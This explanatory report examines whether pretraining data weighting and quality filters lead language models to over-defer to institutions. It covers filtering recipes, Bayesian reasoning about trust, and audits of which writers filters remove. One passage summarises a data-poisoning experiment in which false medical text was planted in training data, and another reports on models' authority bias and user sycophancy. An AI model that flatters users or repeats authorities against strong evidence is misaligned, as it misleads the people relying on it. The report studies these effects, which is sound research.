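# Does giving more weight to authoritative sources teach language models to follow institutions when they are wrong?

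## The question, and when trusting an institution is a mistake

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and gives a probability to each word that could come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Developers build these models in stages. In the first and largest stage, pretraining, the model works through a very large body of text (the corpus) while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts its internal numbers to improve its predictions. *Language Models* (Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith, 2023) explains that a model that completes a sentence about the signing of the Declaration of Independence with "1776" has learned a fact only in the sense that its numbers now encode which words tend to follow which.

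After pretraining, post-training shapes how the model answers. Developers show it examples of good answers and reward outputs that people prefer. For maths and code, they can also reward correct answers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Few disputed questions about medicine or public policy have an agreed answer to check against, so what a model says about them probably depends more on the pretraining text and on the people who rate its answers.

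Source weighting is any choice that makes text from some sources count for more in training, either by repeating it or by removing other text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the technical report on a fully open family of models, gives an example in which the 40% of web text with the lowest quality scores is dropped and the top 5% is repeated seven times.

Developers often favour sources such as encyclopedias, established news, academic writing and official publications. Much of this text states the official positions of government bodies, professional associations and similar institutions. Those positions are usually right, but occasionally an institution holds to a wrong one even though evidence against it is public. The question is whether giving these sources more weight teaches models to side with the institution in those cases too.

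### Why developers favour reputable text

Part of the reason is that few developers could afford to train on all of Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages behind most training corpora. It holds around 250 billion pages, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024). Developers therefore have to choose which pages to use, and the choice affects how good the model is. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which describes a dataset of openly licensed text, cites several results in which models performed better when sources were weighted by some notion of quality.

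The other part is accuracy. A model can pick up a false claim simply because the web repeats it a lot, and Serrano and colleagues give the example that vaccines cause autism. Health agencies are right to reject that claim, but a good deal of the web repeats it. Rare falsehoods can also do damage. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, describes an experiment in which Alber and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. According to *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle*, a 2026 review, misinformation in 0.001% of the training tokens (words or pieces of words) was enough to make medically harmful output more likely. Anyone who objects to favouring institutional text has to explain how else they would deal with false claims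 like these.

The case for filtering has limits, though. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on small samples of Common Crawl with and without standard filters. On a sample of about 670 million tokens, models trained on the unfiltered text beat those trained on any of the five filtered versions, once the models were large enough and had trained for long enough. They estimate that for a full-size crawl this could happen from about 10^30 arithmetic operations, so performance is still a reason to filter in smaller training runs. They mainly measured how well the models predicted other text, which is weak evidence of whether a model gets a disputed fact right. But Serrano and colleagues warn that the "quality" that automatic filters score does not correspond to truthfulness either.

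### The suspected chain

The suspicion that weighting teaches models to follow institutions into error bundles together three claims:

1. Weighting shifts the corpus towards official claims (the corpus link).
2. The model absorbs those claims, or learns to trust the sources that make them (the belief link).
3. The model then repeats an official claim although better evidence is available to it (the deference link).

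As shorthand, we say a model believes a claim to the extent that it gives the claim a high probability or asserts it consistently however the question is worded.

To establish the corpus link, someone would have to take particular disputed questions and count the passages for and against the official position, before and after weighting. Developers clearly do repeat reputable sources. *Small edits, large models* (2026) reports that Wikipedia has a weight of about three in The Pile and between two and five in RedPajama and Dolma, all open training corpora. But that isn't enough to establish the link, because an encyclopedia article may set out the case against an agency at length, and much of the contrary evidence first appears in academic journals. Favouring these sources could shift the corpus away from an official position on some questions.

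Testing the belief link calls for two models that differ only in how much weight their training gave to each source. Asking both about disputed facts, without supplying documents, would show whether one had absorbed more official claims. Testing trust in sources calls for invented facts that no training text could contain, with conflicting versions attributed to different kinds of source. The distinction matters because an absorbed claim affects answers about that claim, while a learned habit of trusting an agency would carry over to its future announcements.

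Evidence from models already in use is harder to interpret. *Small edits, large models* examines a campaign of animal-welfare edits to Wikipedia and argues that the leading models already contain the edits' content. It also notes that the same information appeared in trade publications and press releases, so the models need not have learned it from Wikipedia, let alone because Wikipedia was given extra weight. Alber and colleagues' experiment gives clearer evidence of causation because they planted the text. However, they varied the claims in the corpus, not the weight given to each source.

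A test of the deference link must present the model with an official position that is wrong when good contrary evidence is available, either in the prompt or demonstrably in what the model already knows. The test also needs matching cases in which the institution is right, because otherwise a model that contradicts every authority would get a perfect score. Discussing their own results in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) similarly say that a fuller evaluation should measure both whether models reject false claims and whether they successfully use correct evidence.

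Language models can follow authorities into error. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested eleven models in *Who Endorsed It?* and found that wrong endorsements misled the models more as the endorser's stated expertise rose. The study does not show whether source weighting causes this behaviour, because the researchers compared finished models and did not vary the training corpus. The behaviour might come from post-training, or from ordinary text in which experts are mostly right.

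### When following an agency is correct

Warranted trust means believing a source to the degree that its record and the other evidence justify. Over-deference means believing or repeating an official position more firmly than that. A small calculation shows where warranted trust becomes over-deference.

Suppose a food-safety agency declares an additive harmless at permitted doses, and that it has been right on 95% of such claims. The odds that it is right are then 19 to 1. A new study comes out which the agency has not considered, with a result that is five times likelier if the agency is wrong than if it is right. Bayes' rule says to multiply the odds by the ratio of those two likelihoods:

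odds afterwards = odds before × P(evidence if the agency is right) / P(evidence if the agency is wrong)

That gives 19 × 1/5 = 3.8 to 1, or a probability of 3.8/4.8, about 79%. Counting cases gives the same answer. Out of 2,000 such claims, the agency is right on 1,900 and wrong on 100. If a study like this turns up for 10% of the right claims and 50% of the wrong ones, it turns up for 190 right claims and 50 wrong ones, so the agency is right in 190 of the 240 cases.

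So a model that has to give one answer should still give the agency's. It will be wrong about one time in five, but those errors don't mean it was a mistake to trust the agency.

Now make the evidence fifty times likelier if the agency is wrong. The odds fall to 19/50 = 0.38 to 1, and the agency has about a 28% chance of being right. A model that goes on giving the agency's answer is over-deferring. The crossover comes where the evidence is nineteen times likelier if the agency is wrong, because that exactly cancels the agency's record. With a different record the crossover moves a lot:

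| Agency's record on such claims | Chance it is right after fivefold evidence | Chance it is right after fiftyfold evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 80% (4 to 1) | 44% | 7% |
| 95% (19 to 1) | 79% | 28% |
| 99% (99 to 1) | 95% | 66% |

Over-deference also comes in degrees. If a model still asserts the agency's claim with 95% confidence after seeing the fivefold evidence against it, its answer is right but its confidence is too high. A test that records only which answer the model picks won't detect this. A model can also defer too little. If it rejects the claims of an agency that is right 95% of the time whenever there is fivefold evidence against them, it will be wrong in about four out of five of those cases.

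The inputs to this arithmetic are hard to get. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) suggests that past track records may be the best evidence a novice has for choosing between experts, but a novice often can't tell which of an expert's past answers were correct. A track record also depends on which claims are counted. An agency might be right on 95% of everything it publishes but do considerably worse on contested claims, which are presumably the ones people ask chatbots about.

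The calculation assumes as well that the agency has not already weighed the new study. The philosopher Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, has an example that shows why this matters. You trust your weather forecaster completely, and she puts the chance of rain at 5%, but she doesn't know that you have been secretly seeding the clouds. You shouldn't adopt her 5%, and you shouldn't ignore her either. You should believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. Elga writes this as

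P(H | advisor has P′) = P′(H | X)

where H is the claim, P′ stands for the advisor's probabilities and X is whatever you know that she doesn't. Once the forecaster has heard about the seeding, X is empty and her number stands as it is. Likewise, if the agency has read the study and kept its position, the relevant record is how often it turns out right after a challenge of that sort. Marking its ordinary record down for the study as if nobody there had seen it would be a mistake.

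Double counting can also favour the agency. *Argument Screens Off Authority*, an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky on the site Read the Sequences, starts with a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old making equally surprising statements about rocks. With nothing else to go on, a listener has good reason to believe the geologist. But if both then present equally good, full technical cases, the geologist is at most slightly more credible. An expert's belief is evidence mainly because it suggests that good arguments exist, so it adds little once a competent listener has the arguments. It still adds something, because a good authority is more likely to know of counterevidence that the argument leaves out.

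Researchers call it authority bias when the status of a source changes a model's answer while the content stays the same. This is reasonable when the model has only an assertion to go on. It is hard to defend when the prompt contains an agency's whole argument, the argument is weak, and the model still gives the agency's track record full weight.

### Failures that look similar

User sycophancy is a shift towards what the person in the conversation seems to believe or want. It is easy to confuse with over-deference because a user who quotes an agency approvingly puts both kinds of pressure on the model. Kumar and Chopra separated the two effects by keeping the question and the wrong answer fixed and changing only who endorsed that answer, either a "verified source" or a user who claimed to be an expert in the field. In most of the eight models, the source's endorsement changed more answers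 than the user's did.

In some of the open models, they then identified the pattern of internal activity that accompanies each kind of endorsement and removed it while the model was answering. In three models, removing the source pattern cut agreement with wrong sources by 64 to 78 percentage points, while removing the user pattern cut it by at most 11. The effects were less distinct for agreement with wrong users. In OLMo-3.1, one of the three, removing the source pattern reduced that agreement by 37 points, slightly more than removing the user pattern did. Still, training a model to resist users who are wrong evidently doesn't guarantee that it will do the same with sources.

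Outdated knowledge is a different problem again. Olmo 3 appeared in late 2025 with a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023. If an agency reversed itself in the summer of 2023, a model with training text like this might repeat the old position simply because it had seen little or nothing of the new one. The way to find out is to supply the newer evidence. If the answer changes, the model was out of date; if the evidence is strong and the answer stays put, over-deference becomes the likelier explanation. Developers also have cheap remedies for stale knowledge, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions further fine-tuning and access to external databases of recent facts. (Weighting can make staleness worse, if an old copy of a favoured source gets several repetitions and the corrections get one. A newer copy would fix that.)

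Finally, a model can report an official view without endorsing it. "The agency considers this additive safe" is true if the agency considers it safe, even if the additive is harmful. Some mentions of official views are polite or a sensible precaution. Serrano and colleagues, for example, think a model that gives medical advice should disclose that its output may not match the medical community's consensus. A test that counted every mention of an official view as deference would therefore find far too much deference. In most cases, the wording of the question determines whether the official view is enough of an answer. Someone who asks what the agency advises should get the agency's advice, but someone who asks whether the additive is safe and gets only the agency's view will probably take it as the model's answer. If the prompt included strong contrary evidence and the reply left it out,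 the reply can fairly be counted as repeating the official position too firmly.

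## How sources are given more weight in training data

Data teams decide which sites to collect, what counts as good text, how much of the rest to discard and how often to repeat what they keep. Any of these choices could introduce a preference for prestigious sources, so whether weighting shifts a corpus towards official claims depends on how teams make them.

The clearest evidence comes from developers who publish their training recipes, as Ettinger and colleagues did for Olmo 3 in 2025. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) and Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) are newer examples. Developers of closed models generally disclose much less, so they could heavily favour particular publishers without outsiders knowing.

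### Crawling and blocking

Most blocking has little to do with authority. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues started with 252.6 billion pages from Common Crawl and removed sites on a blocklist of spam and adult content. They then dropped pages that were too short, too long, too repetitive, full of symbols or not in English. Together these rules removed about 85% of the pages. FineWeb, a widely used public dataset, has a similar blocklist for adult content, according to *GneissWeb* (2025).

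Rules about form can even filter out expert text. Reflection AI applied a standard set of such rules to the mathematical, scientific and programming pages in its final corpus and found that they would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens. Presumably, equations and code trigger rules that developers wrote to catch junk. The company now sorts pages by subject and then filters each subject separately.

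Removing duplicates also changes how much weight sources get. In Olmo 3, it cut 38.7 billion web pages to 9.7 billion. If a thousand sites repost an agency's press release or a viral falsehood word for word, roughly one copy survives. Restatements in different words mostly survive, so a claim that many people write about separately keeps most of its mentions.

Developers favor prestigious sources more openly when they choose where to collect text. Ettinger and colleagues ran their own crawler for PDF documents and started it mainly from academic sites and paper repositories. The resulting documents make up 13.6% of Olmo 3's pretraining tokens. NVIDIA includes Wikipedia and academic texts as separate categories, and its new legal data contains the US Code of Federal Regulations. Regulations mostly state what the law requires, and the government's text is authoritative on that by definition.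 They are relevant to institutional error only where a rule rests on a factual claim, such as what dose is safe.

### Choosing the examples of good text

Developers can't grade billions of pages by hand, so they use a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents. They then drop low-scoring documents or sample them less often. One way to train the classifier is to pick a reference corpus, a set of texts taken as good examples, and teach the classifier to tell those texts from ordinary web pages. A page's score is then the classifier's estimate of the probability that the page came from the reference corpus.

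OpenAI did this for GPT-3, which it described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The reference texts were Wikipedia, books and WebText, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. The filter had no fixed cut-off. For every page it drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, in which most draws are small and a few are large, and kept the page if the draw was greater than one minus the page's score. With OpenAI's settings, a page with score s survived with probability

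P(keep) = (2 − s)^−9

A page with a perfect score of 1 was always kept. The chance of being kept was 42% at a score of 0.9, 2.6% at 0.5, and about 0.2% at 0. The randomness let in a few pages unlike anything in the reference corpus.

GPT-3's recipe fits the suspicion about prestige fairly well, since two of its three kinds of reference text were encyclopedic or published. Later developers found that other reference texts work better. *DataComp-LM* (DCLM, 2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models on web pages chosen by four versions of a classifier that differed only in their reference text. Each version kept the top-scoring 10% of pages.

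| Reference corpus | Average score on 22 tasks (0 = guessing, 100 = perfect) | Accuracy on MMLU exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-style answers and Reddit explanations | 41.0 | 29.2% |
| Mix resembling GPT-3's | 37.5 | 24.4% |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 | 27.0% |
| OpenWebText2, a copy of the WebText idea | 34.7 | 25.0% |

(MMLU is a multiple-choice test with four options, so 25% is what guessing would give. The 22-task average is the more informative column.)

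The winning reference corpus combines OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, with highly rated answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. These sources have essentially no institutional pedigree, and *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) notes that the text is mostly questions and answers rather than encyclopedic or book-style prose.

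The DCLM team also tested filtering by PageRank, which scores a page by the links that lead to it and so comes much closer to measuring prestige directly. In smaller models, keeping the top 20% of pages by PageRank gave an average score of 26.1, against 27.5 with no such filter and 30.2 with the team's own classifier. Links are an imperfect proxy for institutional standing, because shops and social networks also attract many of them. Still, the result offers little encouragement to developers who want to favor well-regarded sites.

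FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, doesn't use a reference corpus. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) explains that the team had the language model Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5. Grading all 15 trillion tokens this way would have been very expensive, so they trained a small classifier to copy the grades, ran it over the whole dataset, and kept pages with a grade of at least 3. The team prompted Llama to focus on school-level knowledge to avoid favouring highly technical pages, including prestigious ones such as abstracts of research papers.

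Current recipes build on these two methods. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added two collections of chatbot conversations to DCLM's reference texts. They also sorted pages into 24 topics and ranked each page only against others on the same topic. For Beam, Reflection AI had a language model label several hundred thousand pages as worth keeping or not, and trained its own classifier on the labels.

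In both cases, "good" depends heavily on what existing language models write or approve of. This could indirectly give authority more weight. If the grading model scores official-sounding text higher, the classifier will learn to do the same, and the next model will train on the result. Whether this happens is an open question, and answering it would require grading matched pages that differ only in whose position they defend.

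### Cut-offs and the gains that justify them

Developers usually pick a cut-off by training small models on several versions of the data and comparing the results. In DCLM, keeping 10% of pages gave an average score of 41.0, while keeping 15% gave 39.8 and keeping 20% gave 38.7. *FLUX* (2026) reports its best results from keeping 27% of tokens, with worse results at 31% and 33%. Small changes in the cut-off can change the corpus a lot. Lowering FineWeb-Edu's cut-off from 3 to 2 would leave 5.4 trillion tokens instead of 1.3 trillion, according to *GneissWeb*.

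The best quality cut-off seems to loosen as models get larger. Reflection AI divided English web pages into twenty quality tiers and found that its smallest test models did best on the top three, and its largest on the top six. Since the final model was far larger, the company kept the top nine, or 45% of the text. This is consistent with the finding by Mohri and colleagues that large enough models can do better on unfiltered text. If the trend continues, developers will probably use quality scores to exclude less text as training runs grow, although they can still use them to choose which text to repeat.

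Filtering improves models substantially. In models with about 1.7 billion parameters, the FineWeb-Edu filter raised accuracy on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Models trained on English web text filtered with DCLM's classifier needed about 1.35 times as much computation to predict general web text as well as models trained on text filtered with Reflection AI's classifier. A developer who gave up filtering at this scale would have to use more computation or accept a worse model.

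However, these benchmarks can't show whether filtering makes a model defer too much. The answer keys of MMLU and ARC mostly contain textbook answers, so a filter chosen to raise these scores will favour text that teaches textbook answers. The practice works because textbooks are nearly always right on such questions. But if a filter made models worse on the few questions where the textbook is wrong, a team tuning on these benchmarks wouldn't notice, and might even see scores rise slightly.

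### Repeating favoured sources

Repetition is where GPT-3's preference for Wikipedia shows up most clearly. The number of times a model goes through a source during training is

passes = share of training mix × total training tokens / size of source

GPT-3 trained on 300 billion tokens. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists Wikipedia at 3 billion tokens and 3% of the training mix, which gives 0.03 × 300 / 3 = 3.0 passes. The paper reports 3.4, and rounding can explain the gap, since a share of 3.4% would appear as 3%. Filtered Common Crawl had 410 billion tokens and made up 60% of the mix, which gives 0.60 × 300 / 410 = 0.44 passes. Training therefore left out more than half of the filtered web text but used the average Wikipedia sentence more than three times.

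OpenAI gave a sentence in Wikipedia nearly eight times the weight of a sentence in filtered web text. It said it sampled more often from datasets it considered higher quality. But Wikipedia supplied only about one training token in thirty. If a claim appears once in Wikipedia and five hundred times in the filtered web text, the extra weight would hardly matter. It would matter much more for a claim that few other pages mention.

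Olmo 3 looks quite different. Dividing the tokens in its pretraining mix by the tokens available from each source gives the following averages:

| Source in Olmo 3 | Share of pretraining mix | Average passes |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Computer code | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| arXiv research papers | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.68 |

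Maths and code are repeated most because Ettinger and colleagues set the proportions to score well on benchmarks that include a lot of maths, code and science. They trained many tiny models on different mixtures, used the results to predict how any mixture would affect each benchmark task, and looked for the mixture with the best predicted average. Web pages are repeated less on average, but the best-scoring ones appear up to seven times. Reflection AI is more cautious about repetition and lets its best web pages appear only about twice.

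There is some evidence that curated sources add less when the web data is already well filtered. *DataComp-LM* tested training mixes in which a third of the data came from Wikipedia, books, research papers, code and a question-and-answer site. Adding these sources raised the average score for three weaker web datasets, for example from 23.7 to 25.9, but lowered it from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM's own filtered dataset. The test doesn't isolate the effect of prestigious sources, since the added data includes code as well as encyclopedias, but it gives developers less reason to repeat Wikipedia in training than they had in 2020.

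Developers also turn Wikipedia into questions for training, so counting passes over the original text understates its role. After pretraining, Olmo 3 goes through a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens, including 3 billion tokens of reading-comprehension questions that a language model wrote from Wikipedia passages. That is more than the 2.5 billion tokens of plain Wikipedia and Wikibooks in the pretraining mix, though the shorter stage also has almost twice as much quiz material made from Reddit threads. NVIDIA also turns statements from Wikipedia into short questions with answers. In a test on a smaller model, adding these near the end of training raised accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, from 40% to 50%.

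For disputed facts, text like this may matter more than several extra passes over the original article. An article can include both an agency's view that an additive is safe and two recent studies that contradict it, but the person or model writing a question with one short correct answer has to choose a side or leave the dispute out.

### What the scores measure

A quality score could reflect the standing of the source, the truth of the text or the way it is written, but developers don't claim that it reflects any of these. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) defines quality as a classifier's predicted usefulness for pretraining, and describes this as only a proxy for benchmark performance.

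Popular classifiers don't agree well on what quality is. Reflection AI tested them on a small set of pages that people had picked as clearly good or clearly bad. Given one page of each kind, DCLM's classifier would score the good one higher about 65% of the time and FineWeb-Edu's about 52%, where chance would be 50%. The company chose difficult cases, such as well-written pages on taboo subjects, so the classifiers should do better on typical pages. On a more ordinary sample, the figures were 60% for DCLM's and 66% for FineWeb-Edu's, though a language model, not people, had decided which of those pages were good. If these classifiers were all measuring truth or authority, they should agree much more with each other and with human judges.

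There is fairly direct evidence that style affects the scores DCLM's classifier gives. It scores a page by its words and short phrases, and *Predictive Data Selection* (2025) lists the ones that raise the score most. They include "Why", "Answer:", "Question:", "Additionally", "ELI5" (the name of a Reddit forum) and "Edit:", which Reddit users write when they amend a post. These terms reflect the format of the reference corpus, and a page that answers a question wrongly could contain all of them.

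In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2026) tested whether filtering selects text that resembles the reference corpus. They trained small models on increasingly selective portions of web text. Stricter filtering generally improved scores on ARC's easier questions. But for most reference corpora, it eventually made the models worse at predicting the reference corpus itself, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text.

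The explanation lies in how the score works. For an ideal classifier it is

score = p_ref / (p_ref + p_web)

where p_ref is how common a kind of document is in the reference corpus and p_web how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of document makes up 2% of the reference corpus and 1% of the web. It scores 2/3, or 0.67. Another kind makes up 0.1% of the reference corpus and 0.01% of the web, and scores 10/11, or 0.91. The second kind wins even though the first is twenty times as common in the reference corpus. What counts is being unlike the ordinary web, and since much of the ordinary web is junk, the filter mostly succeeds by removing junk.

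This weakens the case that using a prestigious reference corpus would bring its claims into the training data. If Wikipedia and the ordinary web repeat an official claim at similar rates, an ideal classifier would gain nothing by rewarding the claim, because it doesn't help tell the two apart. Tone and layout are much better for that. The study used models of at most 1.3 billion parameters, and none of its reference corpora was Wikipedia or a news archive, so the result is only indirect evidence about prestigious references. Still, Nait Saada and colleagues conclude that the scores mostly reflect similarity of style or subject.

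An experiment from May 2026 changed the style while trying to leave the content alone. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, took 100,000 web pages from FineWeb and had a language model rewrite them in the manner of Wikipedia, with instructions to preserve the information. They then scored both versions with three classifiers. FineWeb-Edu's average score rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and the other two rose by slightly more. At the usual cut-off of 3, rewriting reversed FineWeb-Edu's decision for about 7% of pages, letting in text that the filter would otherwise have rejected. (That is the figure in the paper's abstract. The results section gives 6% for FineWeb-Edu and just over 7% for another classifier.)

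Rewriting raised average scores in all 26 subject areas that the researchers tested. Most pages in the sample scored too far below the cut-off for a gain of 0.3 points to lift them over it, so 7% is a large share of the pages that were anywhere near it. Scores still depend heavily on subject matter, and science pages score among the highest even before rewriting. Some of the gain may be deserved, because a language model that tidies a messy page could make it easier to learn from, though the researchers acknowledge that automatic rewriting introduces some inaccuracies.

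Part of the problem comes from the grades that the classifier is trained to reproduce. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz picked 100 documents whose scores changed most with rewriting and asked students to grade them by FineWeb-Edu's criteria. The students' grades averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. Because of how the documents were picked, the typical gap is probably smaller.

Neither study directly tested whether a page's truth affects its score. Such a test would replace a correct claim in a well-written page with a false one in the same tone and check whether the score drops. A similar test for authority would change only the institution named in the page. Based on how these classifiers work, both changes would probably affect the score only slightly, except perhaps where a grading model detects the false claim and lowers it.

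### Direct and indirect prestige

In the published recipes, direct favouritism mainly benefits academic publishing. Academic PDFs, arXiv papers and Wikipedia together make up about 14.5% of Olmo 3's pretraining mix, and nearly all of that is academic. For the 76% that comes from general web pages, a page's weight depends on its topic and a score computed from its text. Similarly, only one of Beam's roughly forty signals for web pages depends on the web address, and it records whether the site falls into a category on a blocklist. A health agency's page is therefore compared with a hobbyist's page on the same topic by its text.

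Institutions have an advantage, however, because they employ people to write clear, well-organised prose. *The FineWeb Datasets* shows the effect across whole corpora. A model trained on FineWeb-Edu predicts Wikipedia and academic papers better than one trained on FineWeb, but it is worse at predicting Reddit, 4chan and tweets in African American English. The filter used to make FineWeb-Edu didn't take into account who published a page, yet the corpus shifted towards formal sources. The shift didn't include all official text, since pages about business, finance and law became less common.

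Indirect favouritism towards some sources could quite easily become direct. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* scores pages with ten classifiers and takes the median for each website. If a developer used these medians to decide which sites to crawl, a site's writing style would work much like prestige. A badly written page on a well-written site would be more likely to be crawled, and a good page on a messy forum would be less likely.

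For disputed questions, it matters whether a filter favours prestige or style. If it favoured agencies by name, it would also favour their errors. A filter that favours formal prose also favours contrary evidence in journals, so the evidence most likely to lose weight is what people first write down informally, such as side effects that patients compare on a forum months before anyone runs a study.

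## Auditing what quality filters remove

Anyone with a copy of a filter can check what it removes without training a language model. Most published audits have looked at whose writing gets through, and at least one group has looked at political viewpoint. These audits are relevant to the corpus link, but none sorts pages by whether they agree with an official position.

The auditor labels a sample of unfiltered pages by author group, dialect, region or viewpoint, runs the filter, and calculates the share of each group's pages that the filter keeps. Dividing one group's share by another's gives a relative rate. If the filter keeps 60% of group A's pages and 40% of group B's, it keeps B's pages at 40/60, or about 67%, of A's rate.

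Developers usually apply several filters in a row, which can widen the gap. If a second filter keeps the same shares and its decisions are independent of the first filter's within each group, then 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of A's pages survive both, compared with 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of B's, so B's survival rate falls to 44% of A's. If B wrote 10% of the original pages, it wrote 6.9% of those left after one filter and 4.7% of those left after two. Real filters overlap, though. If the second one flagged only pages that the first had already removed, B's survival rate would stay at 67% of A's. Multiplying the results for separate filters could therefore exaggerate the gap, so an auditor has to run the whole pipeline.

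Group B's pages might be shorter or cover topics that score badly, so a gap doesn't show that the filter reacts to the group itself. Auditors can compare pages on the same topic, or use regression, which estimates the effect of one factor with the others held fixed. The raw gap also matters when assessing the filter's effect on the corpus, because text removed for being short is still missing from it.

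### High-school newspapers

Much of this work goes back to *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022). The researchers rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. The rebuilt filter distinguished reference texts from ordinary web pages about 92% of the time on text it wasn't trained on.

To see whose writing this filter would keep, they needed similar writing from many different places, and they chose US high-school newspapers. They collected 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools and used ZIP codes to match the schools to census data. Their main regression covers 968 schools and estimates how a school's average quality score varies with its surroundings. On a scale from 0 to 100, the statistically significant effects were:

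| Difference between two schools, with the other factors equal | Difference in average score |
|---|---|
| County entirely urban instead of entirely rural | +6.9 |
| 10 percentage points more adults with a degree | +0.6 |
| Local home values twice as high | +1.0 |
| Twice as many students | +0.6 |
| Public instead of private | +1.5 |

These effects are small individually, but they add up. By these estimates, a school in an entirely urban county where 60% of adults have a degree would score about 13 points higher than one in an entirely rural county where 15% do and homes cost an eighth as much. How much that matters depends on how the developer uses the scores. Under GPT-3's sampling rule, an article that scores 0.43 is about twice as likely to be kept as one that scores 0.30.

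Together, the factors explain only 14% of the variation in schools' average scores. Home values also stopped being significant when the researchers added the schools' racial make-up to the regression. When they added the local Republican vote instead, both home values and rural location lost significance. These factors are closely correlated, so it's hard to say which is responsible. The sample also isn't representative, because it includes only schools that used a particular website template.

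Subject matter had much larger effects. Among 10,000 opinion articles, Gururangan and colleagues estimate that a piece entirely about Trump and the presidential election would score 35 points higher than one about food. Doubling an article's length raised its score by 9 points, and using words like "I" or "you" lowered it by 5. That last effect is small, but it disadvantages people who report their own experiences, such as patients describing a side effect.

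The researchers also compared the filter's scores with other standards of good writing, including factual accuracy. They scored about 9,900 articles from news outlets that fact-checkers rate reliable and 7,700 from outlets rated unreliable, and found no significant difference in their scores. With samples this large, any real difference is probably small.

This result is awkward for two opposite views of filtering. The classifier's reference corpus was full of mainstream news, but this didn't make it any good at keeping out unreliable news. On the other hand, a challenge to an official position should get through easily if it reads like a news article. (The ratings apply to whole outlets, so the test can't show how the filter treats a particular false claim.)

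The filter's scores didn't match other human judgements well either. On 12,100 essays from an English-language exam, they correlated at only 0.12 with the examiners' marks, and the essay question mattered far more. Essays on whether advertisements exaggerate products' quality scored about 69 points higher than essays on whether it is best to travel in a group. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, poetry and plays scored below non-fiction and novels, and below the fan fiction included for comparison.

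### Individuals, organisations and prestige

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested filters on a much broader sample than high-school newspapers. They collected 10.3 million websites that had an "about" page, and used those pages to infer whether an individual or an organisation ran the site, what it covered, where it was based and what the owner did for a living. They then ran ten filters on another page from each site, six that measured quality and four that checked whether the text was in English.

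For filters that give scores, one of their tests kept only about the top 10% of pages. A group that a filter treated like the average would therefore have about 10% of its pages kept. Four of the quality classifiers differed only in their reference corpus:

| Reference corpus | Individuals | Organisations | News and media sites | Research and university sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix resembling GPT-3's | 15% | 8% | 27% | 22% |
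| Pages popular on Reddit | 14% | 9% | 32% | 16% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | 11% | 10% | 28% | 22% |
| Wikipedia | 12% | 9% | 17% | 26% |

News and research sites are kept at up to three times the average rate. This is good evidence that such classifiers shift a corpus towards journalism and scholarship. It doesn't necessarily mean a shift towards official positions, since both kinds of site also publish dissent.

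Organisations scored lower than individuals, although Lucy and colleagues had expected them to score higher because of their editorial resources. Part of the reason is that many of the organisations are shops and manufacturers whose pages are mostly product names. But even among sites on the same topic, individuals usually scored higher under every classifier in the table except the one based on Wikipedia's citations.

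This counts against the idea that filters reward anything institutional. But we can learn little from it about health agencies or professional associations, because they must be a tiny fraction of the 7.7 million organisations in the data and the researchers didn't separate them out. An agency's guidance is probably more like the text on a research site than the text on a furniture shop's site.

Lucy and colleagues also matched people's occupations to survey ratings of occupational prestige. For the quality filters that give scores, the correlation between an occupation's prestige and its pages' average score was between 0.17 and 0.23, which accounts for only about 3 to 5% of the variation between occupations. Subject matter seems to explain the pattern better. With the mix resembling GPT-3's, 38% of pages from correspondents' websites and 37% of those from game developers' scored in the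 top 10%, while a third of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom 10%.

The English-language filters had a different bias. One was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe, although all the pages had already passed a basic check for English. Some of the removed pages contained passages in a second language, and others had names of people or places that the software mistook for another language. The bias could matter in a dispute where the early evidence comes from doctors or regulators in Asia.

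### Dialect and banned words

Some filters drop every page that contains a banned word, instead of scoring pages. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined C4, a web corpus built with such a filter. Its list of banned words includes slurs and pornographic terms, but also the word "sex". The researchers recreated the corpus without this filter to see what it had removed.

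A statistical model estimated the dialect of each page. The blocklist had removed 42% of the pages labelled as African American English and 32% of those labelled as Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% of those labelled as White-aligned English. Pages labelled as African American English therefore survived at about 62% of the rate for White-aligned English (58% compared with 93.8%).

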